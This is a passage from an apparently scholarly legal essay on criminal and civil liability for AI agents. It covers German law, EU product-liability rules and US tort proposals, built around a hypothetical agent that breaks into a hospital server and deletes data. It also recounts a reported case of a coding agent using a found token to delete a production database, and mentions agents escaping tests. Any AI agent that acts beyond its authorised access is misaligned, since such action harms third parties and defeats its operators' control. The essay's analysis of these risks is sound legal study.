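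Ibold also argues that using AI does not in itself make a product more dangerous. A general offence would cover low-risk and high-risk systems alike, whereas the AI Act sets stricter duties for greater risks. She regards criminal law as a last resort, so she would enforce the Act's specific duties mainly through fines and use criminal penalties, if at all, only for the practices the Act prohibits outright. The Act already provides for fines on companies of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for those practices.

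This is a good argument against an offence covering every AI product. It is less persuasive against a narrow offence covering agents that can act on other people's systems without approval, because the people these agents might harm cannot protect themselves by choosing a different product. The narrow offence would still miss some dangers. Kızılırmak points out that Hilgendorf's proposal concentrates on manufacturers, although a private individual can build many autonomous programs and distribute them online.

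The condition that harm must occur makes punishment depend partly on luck, and some scholars consider such conditions incompatible with the principle of guilt. Defenders reply that the condition only limits punishment for conduct that is already wrong. This reply works for Hilgendorf's proposal if releasing an agent without adequate safeguards deserves punishment by itself, but it would not work for an offence that covered careful releases and used the later harm to justify the penalty.

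#### Would it discourage innovation?

Sachoulidou doubts that such an offence would encourage innovation and fears it might hold back systems that improve by learning. A company might keep a useful agent off the market because its engineers were afraid of prison. Kızılırmak replies that companies can create much greater risks than individuals, so the people who run them must face the threat of punishment. The legislature could also forbid leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

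Uncertainty can discourage innovation too. Despite her doubts, Sachoulidou favours legislation, partly because clearer rules would help the industry, but she sees no obvious legislature for the task. Most EU member states do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise, while the EU can harmonise criminal law only under limited conditions. The effect on innovation would probably depend more on an offence's wording than on its existence, because a developer can plan for a required test but not for a judge's later view of what was "adequate".

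### Statutes that assign responsibility beforehand

Legislatures have been more willing to write special rules for automated driving, where they can identify the vehicle and the person in the driver's seat. France adopted such rules in 2021. Under them, according to Giannini and Kwik, the driver is not criminally liable for an offence that results from the vehicle's operation while an automated system controls it under the approved conditions. The driver must stay ready to take over when asked, and becomes liable again after taking over or once the time allowed for doing so has passed.

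Under the French rule, a court examines the manufacturer's conduct if an accident happens while the system is in control. The manufacturer can be liable for negligent killing or injury, but only if the prosecution proves fault under the ordinary Penal Code.

In the United Kingdom, the Law Commissions recommended a similar approach in 2022. Once the authorities had approved a self-driving feature, the person in the driver's seat would be immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove while the feature was on. That person would still have to respond to a clear request to take over. Giannini and Kwik criticise the Commissions for not specifying how much time the person should get to respond, and recommend special training and a licence.

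The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the main structure of these proposals. It also created offences for companies that withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. These offences are a promising model for AI agents, because an offence of concealing test results is easier to define than one of releasing an unsafe product. This approach would also avoid punishing developers merely for measuring a risk.

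Singapore has considered broader rules. Its Penal Code punishes careless conduct with machinery but does not cover software. In 2018 a government committee drafted two offences for computer programs, each punishable by up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars, or both. One would punish anyone who makes, alters or uses a program "so rashly or negligently as to endanger human life", or in a way likely to injure someone. The other covers programs likely to cause injury, danger or annoyance to the public. It would punish anyone who has authority to stop or direct such a program and knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

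The committee saw no immediate need for new legislation and feared that acting before other countries might drive AI companies away. Giannini and Kwik object that the second offence is extremely broad, because almost any program might annoy the public. They also ask how probable an injury must be before it counts as "likely".

A 2021 report by the Singapore Academy of Law's reform committee found that the drafts did not define the duty of care precisely enough. It discussed standards for particular technologies, such as a rule that a user must take control of a car when an accident has closed the road. Giannini and Kwik contrast this with the British approach, under which a self-driving car would have to respond by itself if a police officer ordered it to stop. Singapore could instead make the user responsible for stopping it.

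Italy has moved closest to an offence for missing safeguards. Article 24 of its Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, instructs the government to introduce such offences by decree within twelve months. They are to cover people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The article also calls for rules that take account of how much control a person actually had over the system. Nobody can commit these offences until a decree defining them is in force. The law did directly create a separate crime, the harmful distribution of deepfakes without the victim's consent.

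### How the hospital case would come out

The French and British driving rules do not apply to an agent that tidies databases. The results under the other models would probably be as follows, assuming that the duty of care required the further safeguard:

| Model | Probable result for the developer or its staff |
|---|---|
| German negligence law, missing safeguard | Acquittal, unless evidence about this departure removes the one-in-three doubt |
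| German negligence law, failure to suspend | Conviction possible if the managers had to suspend the agent at the time of the injury |
| German regulatory fine | No fine for the injury unless someone committed an offence |
| Special corporate liability for AI harm | No need to find the careless employee, but the one-in-three doubt remains |
| Freund's offence | Conviction possible from the day of release, if software counts as an "object" |
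| Hilgendorf's offence | Conviction likely |
| Lohmann's offence | Acquittal, unless the agent goes on learning in use |
| Singapore's draft on careless programming | Depends on whether the court considers the danger of one task or of a year's tasks |
| Offence that Italy's law calls for | Conviction likely if the delayed operation put the patient in concrete danger |

Singapore's second draft offence could also apply to the software firm, because the firm had the authority to stop the agent. But the firm would be guilty only if it knowingly failed to take reasonable steps, which is hard to prove if the developer never disclosed how often the agent leaves its authorised systems.

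The models differ more if the hospital restores the schedule in time and nobody gets hurt. No negligence offence would then apply under current German law. Hilgendorf's proposal would apply only if the deletion caused significant property damage, and the Italian offence only if a patient had been in concrete danger. Freund's draft and Singapore's could still lead to a conviction.

The two proposals also differ if the developer adds the safeguard. About one harm a year remains, and one of these might injure a patient. Under Hilgendorf's proposal, the developer would not be guilty if its safeguards were adequate. Freund's wording is less protective, because even a carefully confined agent is capable of injuring someone. His draft refers to injuring people unlawfully, and a court could use the word "unlawfully" to exclude permitted risks. Making the missing safeguard part of the offence, as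 Hilgendorf does, would be safer, because a careful developer would not have to rely on a judge to narrow the text.

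## Civil liability without fault for AI agents

None of these criminal rules would provide money for the patient's treatment. Under European Union law, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The original rules date from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces them for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

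### National laws

A directive takes effect through national statutes. Germany's statute is the first full reform of its product liability law since 1989, according to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), parliament passed the act on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. It applies from 9 December.

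DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, had objected that the bill went beyond the directive in places. It also feared that externally funded collective lawsuits, combined with incomplete rules on the burden of proof, would put German businesses at a disadvantage. But most of the rules on proof come from the directive, so competitors elsewhere in the Union will face them too. Member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive allows it.

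Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky reports that a ministry draft reached parliament on 23 October, but that the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December. A patient in Austria cannot sue a developer under the directive itself, because directives do not create duties between private parties. Until Austria implements the directive, its courts would have to interpret the existing 1988 act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

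### Software as a product

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. Under the directive it is, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for it.

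Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might try the same argument. That argument would not help the developer in the hospital case, because the agent did harm by deleting a file, not by giving advice.

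If the developer is outside the Union, the patient can also claim from the importer or from the developer's authorised representative in the Union. If the developer built the agent on another company's language model, and a defect in that model made the agent defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company.

The software firm only used the agent, so it is not a manufacturer. It could become one by substantially modifying the agent outside the developer's control and putting the modified version into service. Removing the agent's built-in restrictions might count as a substantial modification if the developer had not foreseen that change and it increased the danger. Giving the agent too many passwords probably would not, but the firm may be liable for such careless use under the ordinary law of fault.

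An agent released in the summer of 2026 stays under the old law, even after minor updates. A substantial modification, whether through an update or the system's own continued learning, makes it a new product. A developer that replaces the underlying model in 2027 will therefore find it hard to argue that the old law still applies.

### The patient's losses and the hospital's

Only human beings can claim under the directive. They can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use professionally. In the hospital case, these limits separate the losses as follows:

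| Loss | Who suffers it | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra treatment and lost earnings | The patient | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | The patient | Yes, as far as national law compensates it |
| Restoring the schedule | The hospital | No |
| Income lost while the operating theatre stood empty | The hospital | No |
| Damage to the database the agent was tidying | The software firm | No |

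The patient can claim even if they never bought or used the agent. A health insurer that paid for the treatment can take over that part of the claim. The developer cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, and national law can no longer cap it. Germany's old act capped liability for personal injuries from one defect at 85 million euros.

The rule for data is narrower than the rule for other property. Suppose an agent ruined a laptop that a self-employed physiotherapist used for both work and personal purposes. She could claim for the laptop and her holiday photos, but not for her appointment records or a contact list she used for both purposes.

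Many of the losses agents cause are therefore outside the directive. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. A European company with the same loss could not claim for it under the directive.

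The hospital would have to rely on the German Civil Code, which generally requires fault. Deleting data on the hospital's own server can count as damage to its property. The Federal Court of Justice made such claims easier in 1968, in a case about a contaminated chicken vaccine. Once the victim has shown that a defect for which the manufacturer was responsible caused the damage, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. The developer would struggle to prove this, because the duty of care probably required the further safeguard.

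### When an agent is defective

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The test concerns the product, not its makers' conduct. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and misuse, the effect of other connected products, and any ability to keep learning after release.

According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so a developer cannot use unpredictability as an excuse. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so listing break-ins among the known risks in its manual would not help the developer.

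A court judges an ordinary product by the safety that people could expect when it went on sale. If the manufacturer can still supply updates, it keeps control of the product, and the court instead considers the safety that people could expect when that control ended. The developer of a cloud-based agent usually still has control on the day of an accident. It cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release if its own software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety caused the defect.

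The existence of a better product, or of an improved version of the same one, does not by itself prove that the earlier product was defective. The patient must therefore show more than that the further safeguard exists. The obvious argument is that people are entitled to expect an agent assigned to tidy one firm's database not to delete files in a hospital.

### How fault returns through the word "defect"

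The Federal Court of Justice took two approaches to rare failures under the old law. In 1995 it held that a producer could be liable for a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, even if no inspection could have revealed the crack. In 2009 it considered whether a car's design was defective after the side airbags had gone off without a collision and injured the driver. The court asked which safety measures had been technically possible when the manufacturer sold the car, and whether they were reasonable given their cost and the danger. If no reasonable measure would have removed the danger, the manufacturer might still have been allowed to sell the car with a warning.

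The bottle decision imposes liability without fault. The airbag decision applies almost the same test as the duty of care in criminal law, with the word "defect" in place of "breach".

It is unclear which decision fits an agent. Every copy of a version is the same, so no faulty copy can be compared with a sound one, and a break-in looks like a result of the design. But the agent stays within its authorised systems in 997 of every 1,000 tasks, so to the person injured by a break-in, the failure is as random as an exploding bottle.

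If the developer left out the further safeguard, the patient should win under either approach, because the safeguard was available at a reasonable cost. The choice of approach matters for the one harm a year that remains after the developer adds the safeguard. The developer pays for that harm under the bottle decision, but under the airbag decision the patient may get nothing, for the same reason that the developer escapes punishment.

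The bottle decision is a better model for AI agents than the airbag decision. The preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour supports it, as does the directive's stated purpose of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly through liability without fault. A court that applied the airbag decision to agents would bring permitted risk into a law that is meant to work without it. But the preamble only guides interpretation, and judges are used to asking whether a safer design was reasonable. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to work out when software errors justify damages.

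### The development-risk defence

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the foreseeability requirement in criminal law but is much harder to satisfy. The directive's standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew or a careful competitor would have known. The manufacturer also has to prove the defence, whereas in a criminal trial any doubt about foreseeability helps the defendant.

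The relevant knowledge can also be more recent than the product. The preamble refers to the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, so a developer that can still update its agent should not be able to defend itself by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable at release if it became discoverable before the accident.

The defence covers defects that nobody could discover, but not known defects, including those nobody could remove. The developer in the hospital case has counted the departures, so it cannot use the defence, even if it could have done little about the last third of them. Since the break-ins of 2026, other developers can hardly use it for this kind of behaviour either. The defence may still help a developer whose agent fails in an entirely new way.

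Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, or introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could therefore exclude the defence for AI agents alone.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. German civil procedure gives claimants little access to the other side's documents, so a company that holds all the logs has a large advantage. The directive reduces this advantage by requiring the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can protect trade secrets and can also require the developer to compile new documents, such as a monthly count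 of the agent's departures.

If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The patient's lawyer would argue that deleting a stranger's files is an equally obvious one.

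The court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. In technically complex cases, it also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulties in proving it, despite the disclosure. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that these difficulties are excessive.

This changes the effect of the one-in-three doubt about the further safeguard. If the court treats the break-in itself as the defect, that doubt does not arise. If it treats the missing safeguard as the defect, the two-in-three chance that the safeguard would have blocked the break-in makes the causal link likely, and the patient can win even though the developer's staff would be acquitted. The developer can still rebut the presumption, for instance with logs showing that the agent used a route the safeguard would not have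 blocked.

The developer cannot reduce the patient's claim by blaming the software firm for careless permissions or the hospital for a weak password. Only the patient's own fault, or the fault of someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce it. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the firm or the hospital afterwards.

| Issue | Negligent bodily harm in German law | Product Liability Directive |
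|---|---|---|
| Whose wrongdoing must the court find? | A particular person's | Nobody's |
| The safeguard might not have prevented the harm | Acquittal under the courts' test | The court can presume the causal link if it is likely |
| Nobody could have discovered the danger | No offence | No liability, if the developer proves this |
| Known danger that reasonable care cannot remove | Permitted risk | Open: the bottle and airbag decisions point different ways |
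| The software firm was also careless | May relieve the developer | Does not reduce the patient's claim |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue in national courts, for companies as well as individuals, but it would not have created liability without fault. Claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault, and that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's behaviour, a court could also have presumed that the fault caused the behaviour. For AI systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only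 if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The hospital is the party that the withdrawn proposal would have helped. Its agent-related losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, and a German civil court must be fully convinced of a causal link. If the developer's fault was to leave out the safeguard, a two-in-three chance that the safeguard would have stopped the break-in is probably not enough to prove that link, but it could have been under the proposal. The proposal's rules on evidence would have helped less, because the agent was probably not high-risk.

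In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission left this out of its proposal. Germany could still introduce such a rule, because the Product Liability Directive does not affect national liability on other grounds. The keeper of a car already pays for most injuries it causes, whether or not anyone drove badly. A similar rule for agents would make the software firm pay the patient even if the agent was not defective.

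### Harm during internal tests

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence could apply if the agent entered the hospital's server during an internal test, before the developer had released any version. Several of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

An unreleased agent is not on the market, but a company can put it into service by starting to use it commercially in the Union. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A developer whose staff already use an unreleased agent for ordinary work, such as maintaining the company's website, has therefore arguably put it into service. This argument does not apply to a test, because the purpose of a test is to find out whether the agent is ready for use.

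The Court of Justice decided a related case in 2001, in which a defective fluid made by a public hospital's laboratory ruined a kidney that a Danish hospital was preparing for transplant. The producer was liable even though it had never sold the fluid, because the fluid was used to treat a patient. But the court added that the exemption covers uses the producer did not intend, such as use before manufacture is complete. An agent that escapes from a test fits that description well. If the test ran on servers in the United States, the developer could also argue that the agent was first used outside the Union.

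The patient would probably have to prove fault, which may be possible if, for example, the developer had connected the test to the internet by mistake. Still, it is odd that the patient has a weaker claim when the agent is untested and entirely under the developer's control. American law has a similar gap. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists internal deployment among the situations where product liability has limited scope. A rule that covers dangerous activities rather than products would avoid this problem.

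### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the United States, liability for accidents is mostly governed by state law and usually based on negligence. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. In the hospital case, negligence law could make the developer pay for the two harms a year that the safeguard would prevent, but not for the third, because it would happen even with reasonable care.

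American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the example of a person struck by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast, who can claim compensation even if the blasters took reasonable precautions. Weil wants similar treatment for the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

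Courts usually ask whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and whether it is uncommon. The agent in the hospital case would probably not qualify, because it rarely injures anyone and using an agent for office work is no longer unusual. Training and testing a new frontier model is a better candidate, because only a few companies do it and they cannot fully predict what the model will do. The rule does not require a product on the market, so it could cover a model that escapes from a test. But courts developed the rule for activities such as blasting, and applying it to software would extend it a long way.

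German courts impose strict liability for dangerous activities only where a statute provides for it, as for cars, railways and nuclear plants. Parliament would have to pass such a statute before courts could impose strict liability for harm caused by AI agents.

### The agent as an employee

American employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised the employees carefully. Some writers would apply the same rule to AI agents. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers it a fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts). Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. Otherwise a business could avoid liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with software.

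That argument is convincing for a business's relation to its customers. Schneier gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline lost the case after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Schneier also reports a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google could not defend itself by arguing that users can check the answers or know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling is useful for claims about false information, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. It is less useful in the hospital case, because Google both built the system and published its answers, so the court did not have to choose between a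 developer and a deployer. Even if a court treats an AI system's statement as the company's own, German law generally still requires fault for damages over a false statement.

Another difficulty with the employment model is that an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. A court could ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful for a human. That question is easy to answer for a break-in at a hospital, but harder for an ordinary mistake because, as Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents*, the decisions of AI systems, like those of humans, are inherently imperfect. The court would need to decide whether to compare the agent with a careful person or with other agents, which Ramakrishnan calls the baseline problem.

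It is also unclear who the employer would be. The software firm gave the agent its task, but the developer shaped its behaviour and knew how often it went outside the systems it was authorised to use. Making only the software firm liable would put the cost on the party that knew less about that risk. The patient would be better off if both were liable and divided the cost between them.

In Germany, treating AI agents like employees would do less to create liability without fault. Under the Civil Code, an employer can generally escape liability to a stranger by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. A software firm that had chosen a reputable agent and limited its access could do the same.

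### American proposals in 2026

The White House prefers liability lawsuits to new AI regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

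Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. The main US federal hacking statute requires intent, as German law does, and it is unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should pay. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable. This gap in liability is a serious problem for the White House's position, because the threat of a lawsuit is useful only if a plaintiff can win.

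Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress to fill the gap in liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care.

In the hospital case, the Senate bill would lead to a familiar dispute about what care is reasonable. The developer might also argue that its agent got in with a weak password and needed no special hacking skill. Trahan's draft would avoid the dispute about care and cover the third harm each year as well as the other two.

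At the end of October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or leave no court in which to sue. Weil had earlier proposed letting people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic, as he explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

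The money would come from punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes an award that would reflect both the harm that occurred and the risk that the company irresponsibly created. If an agent disabled one hospital for a day and could easily have disabled hundreds, the developer would pay far more than the one hospital's losses. But the court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and expert witnesses could disagree by several orders of magnitude. German courts do not award punitive damages.

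### Innovation and the charge that liability is premature

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that different liability rules in each American state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law, because standards of conduct for AI are still forming. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies that a federal ban on state AI rules, which Frazier supported, would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place.

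Frazier's point about standards is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. A court applying negligence law has to decide how a careful developer behaves, which Trahan's draft would not require. The European directive would lose this advantage if courts used the airbag decision's test of a reasonable design.

The concern about small developers is more persuasive. Liability for one serious injury could ruin a new company, whereas a large company can absorb the cost. But the patient's loss is the same whatever the developer's size, and if the developer does not pay for it, somebody else must. Different state rules are a real burden, but Congress could address that by passing a single federal liability rule that still gives victims a claim.

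Researchers also disagree about how much AI policy can rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that liability should have the main role because it directly addresses the risks that developers create for others. Weil has the better case for a rare and moderate harm like the patient's, since the injury can be measured afterwards and a solvent company can pay for it. A catastrophe that no company could pay for requires rules that apply before release.

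ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. A legislature could give companies immunity in return for outside audits and openness about their practices, or it could set up a fund that compensates victims whether or not anyone was at fault. Immunity might bring problems to light earlier, but without a fund, victims would bear their own losses. The European directive permits compensation schemes, preferably not financed with public money, for victims who cannot recover because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund paid for by developers could also cover injuries from internal tests if the legislature wrote its rules to include them.

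## Which rules give developers a reason to spend on safety

Damages and compensation funds pay for injuries after they happen. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule and on how many victims receive compensation.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

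B < P × L

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), American negligence decisions depend on this formula, which weighs the costs and benefits of further precaution. A court should therefore compare the price of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, not with all the harm the product causes. The agent in the hospital case causes 1.5 million euros of harm a year. A safeguard that cost 1.2 million and prevented only 1 million of that harm would be a waste of money, even though it would cost less than the total harm.

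The economist Steven Shavell developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the theory as placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it, any that faces no liability will invest too little. In the hospital case, the developer can add the safeguard and the software firm can block connections that the task does not need. If only one of them were liable, the other would have little reason to act.

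The formula depends on estimates of both benefit and harm. Krook warns against assuming that developers can predict their products' benefits while their lawyers argue that harm is unpredictable. The developer in the hospital case cannot argue that harm is unpredictable, because it has counted its agent's departures. German courts do not use a formula to determine guilt, so the model is more useful for predicting what a company will do than for deciding who deserves blame.

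### What the developer saves under each rule

The further safeguard costs 500,000 euros a year and prevents 1 million euros of harm, so a developer that paid for every harm would buy it.

Many victims are never compensated. A hospital may not find out what deleted its schedule, or it may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. If 40 per cent of harms lead to payment, the safeguard saves the developer 40 per cent of 1 million euros under strict liability, or 400,000 euros. That is less than the safeguard costs, so a developer that considers only its own money will not buy it. If 70 per cent of harms lead to payment, the safeguard saves 700,000 euros and the developer buys it.

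Under negligence, a developer that has taken the required care owes nothing, even for the one harm a year that remains. If the duty of care requires the safeguard, buying it frees the developer from liability for all three harms. That is worth 600,000 euros at 40 per cent, which is enough for the developer to invest, but only 450,000 at 30 per cent, which is not.

| Rule | Harms that lead to payment | Yearly cost without the safeguard (euros) | Yearly cost with it (euros) | Does the developer buy it? |
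|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 40% | 600,000 | 700,000 | No |
| Strict liability | 70% | 1,050,000 | 850,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, safeguard required | 30% | 450,000 | 500,000 | No |
| Negligence, safeguard required | 40% | 600,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, risk permitted without the safeguard | None | 0 | 500,000 | No |

If courts treat a risk as permitted even without a given safeguard, the developer owes no damages whether or not it adds the safeguard, so liability gives it no reason to pay for one. Permitted risk does not weaken the incentive to spend on safety as long as courts require the right level of care. If they require too little, no other part of negligence law restores the lost incentive.

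The figures make negligence look better than strict liability when few victims get paid, but they are based on a developer without the safeguard paying for all three harms, although the safeguard would have prevented only two. An American court could hold the developer liable for all three if it asks whether care would more likely than not have prevented each injury, because the chance that the safeguard would have prevented any one of them is two in three. If courts could tell the harms apart and awarded damages only for the two preventable ones, a developer could expect to pay 400,000 euros when 40 per cent of victims get paid, and would decline the safeguard. If courts required near certainty and had only the statistics, the developer would pay nothing.

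The developer also has to guess what the courts will require. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that a court would require the safeguard, its expected payments at 40 per cent fall from 600,000 euros to 300,000, and it does not adopt the safeguard. Under strict liability it does not have to make that guess, which matters because the standard of care in this field is unsettled.

### Research, growth and openness

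A rule that leads a developer to buy an existing safeguard may do little to make the developer look for a better one, slow its growth or report its failures.

| Rule | Known precautions | Research into new ones | Scale of deployment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A reason to buy them if enough victims get paid | A reason to look, because the developer pays for the remaining harm | Every extra task adds to expected payments | Publishing failures helps victims to claim |
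| Negligence, safeguard required | A reason to buy them even if fewer victims get paid | Little, and a discovery may raise the standard | A careful developer pays nothing for extra harm | Records can prove fault, but also care |
| Negligence, risk permitted without the safeguard | None | None | None | Little effect |
| Criminal negligence | A reason for the people in charge, if conviction is likely enough | Little | None for people who took the required care | A reason to avoid written warnings |
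| Offence of skipping or concealing required tests | Indirect, because tests reveal dangers | Indirect | None | A strong reason to report results |

Weil argues that only strict liability rewards the search for new precautions, because negligence requires developers to adopt only well-established ones. Suppose a research project costing 300,000 euros a year would prevent the one harm that remains after the developer adds the safeguard. Under strict liability with 70 per cent of harms paid, success saves 350,000 euros, so the project is worthwhile. Under negligence it saves nothing, and courts may then require the developer to use what it found. Weil slightly overstates the contrast, since a careful manufacturer already has to investigate how its product may fail, although that duty does not require it to invent remedies.

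Even strict liability will not produce enough research if competitors can copy the results. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that AI companies do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. The same problem affects safeguards. If the safeguard in the hospital case costs 500,000 euros regardless of how many tasks the agent performs, it is worth buying only above 500,000 tasks a year. Ten small developers with 100,000 tasks each would each be right not to buy it, although they could share one and prevent harm worth twice its cost.

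Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. With the safeguard, the agent causes an average of 50 cents of harm per task. Under strict liability with full payment, the developer has to add that 50 cents to its price, and customers who gain less than that from a task will not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer could expand to 10 million tasks a year, cause ten harms and pay for none.

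Liability can also discourage openness. Trout and colleagues report that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability. Companies then conceal what they learn from an incident to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as some have done after cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymous, voluntary database for other incidents, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

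### Does the law reward ignorance?

Making liability depend on foreseeability could give a developer a reason not to test its agent. Suppose that a developer pays for 40 per cent of harms if it has counted its agent's departures, but only 20 per cent if it has not, because victims then find it harder to prove that it could have foreseen the danger. A test costs 50,000 euros. A developer that tests and then buys the safeguard spends 550,000 euros a year, while one that does neither expects to pay 300,000 in compensation. The developer therefore saves 250,000 euros a year by doing neither, but other people suffer two more harms.

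A duty to test removes most of this advantage. If courts treat a developer that skipped a reasonable test as if it had known the result, its expected payments rise to 600,000 euros, and testing becomes cheaper. The margin is small, and the developer would again be better off skipping the test if fewer than about 37 per cent of harms led to payment.

Such a duty would require little of the developer in the hospital case. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one departure, provided the agent behaves in the test as it does in use. A test would need about a million tasks to have the same chance of revealing one that ends in harm. Courts should therefore expect a developer to look for departures and not accept the excuse that no test task had hurt anyone.

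Mukherjee and Chang argue that once safety logs and risk assessments are available, a developer has a duty to act on them. They compare this to the duty of tugboat operators to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom. On its own, a duty to act on logs would make keeping them risky for developers, so it works only alongside a duty to keep logs and run tests.

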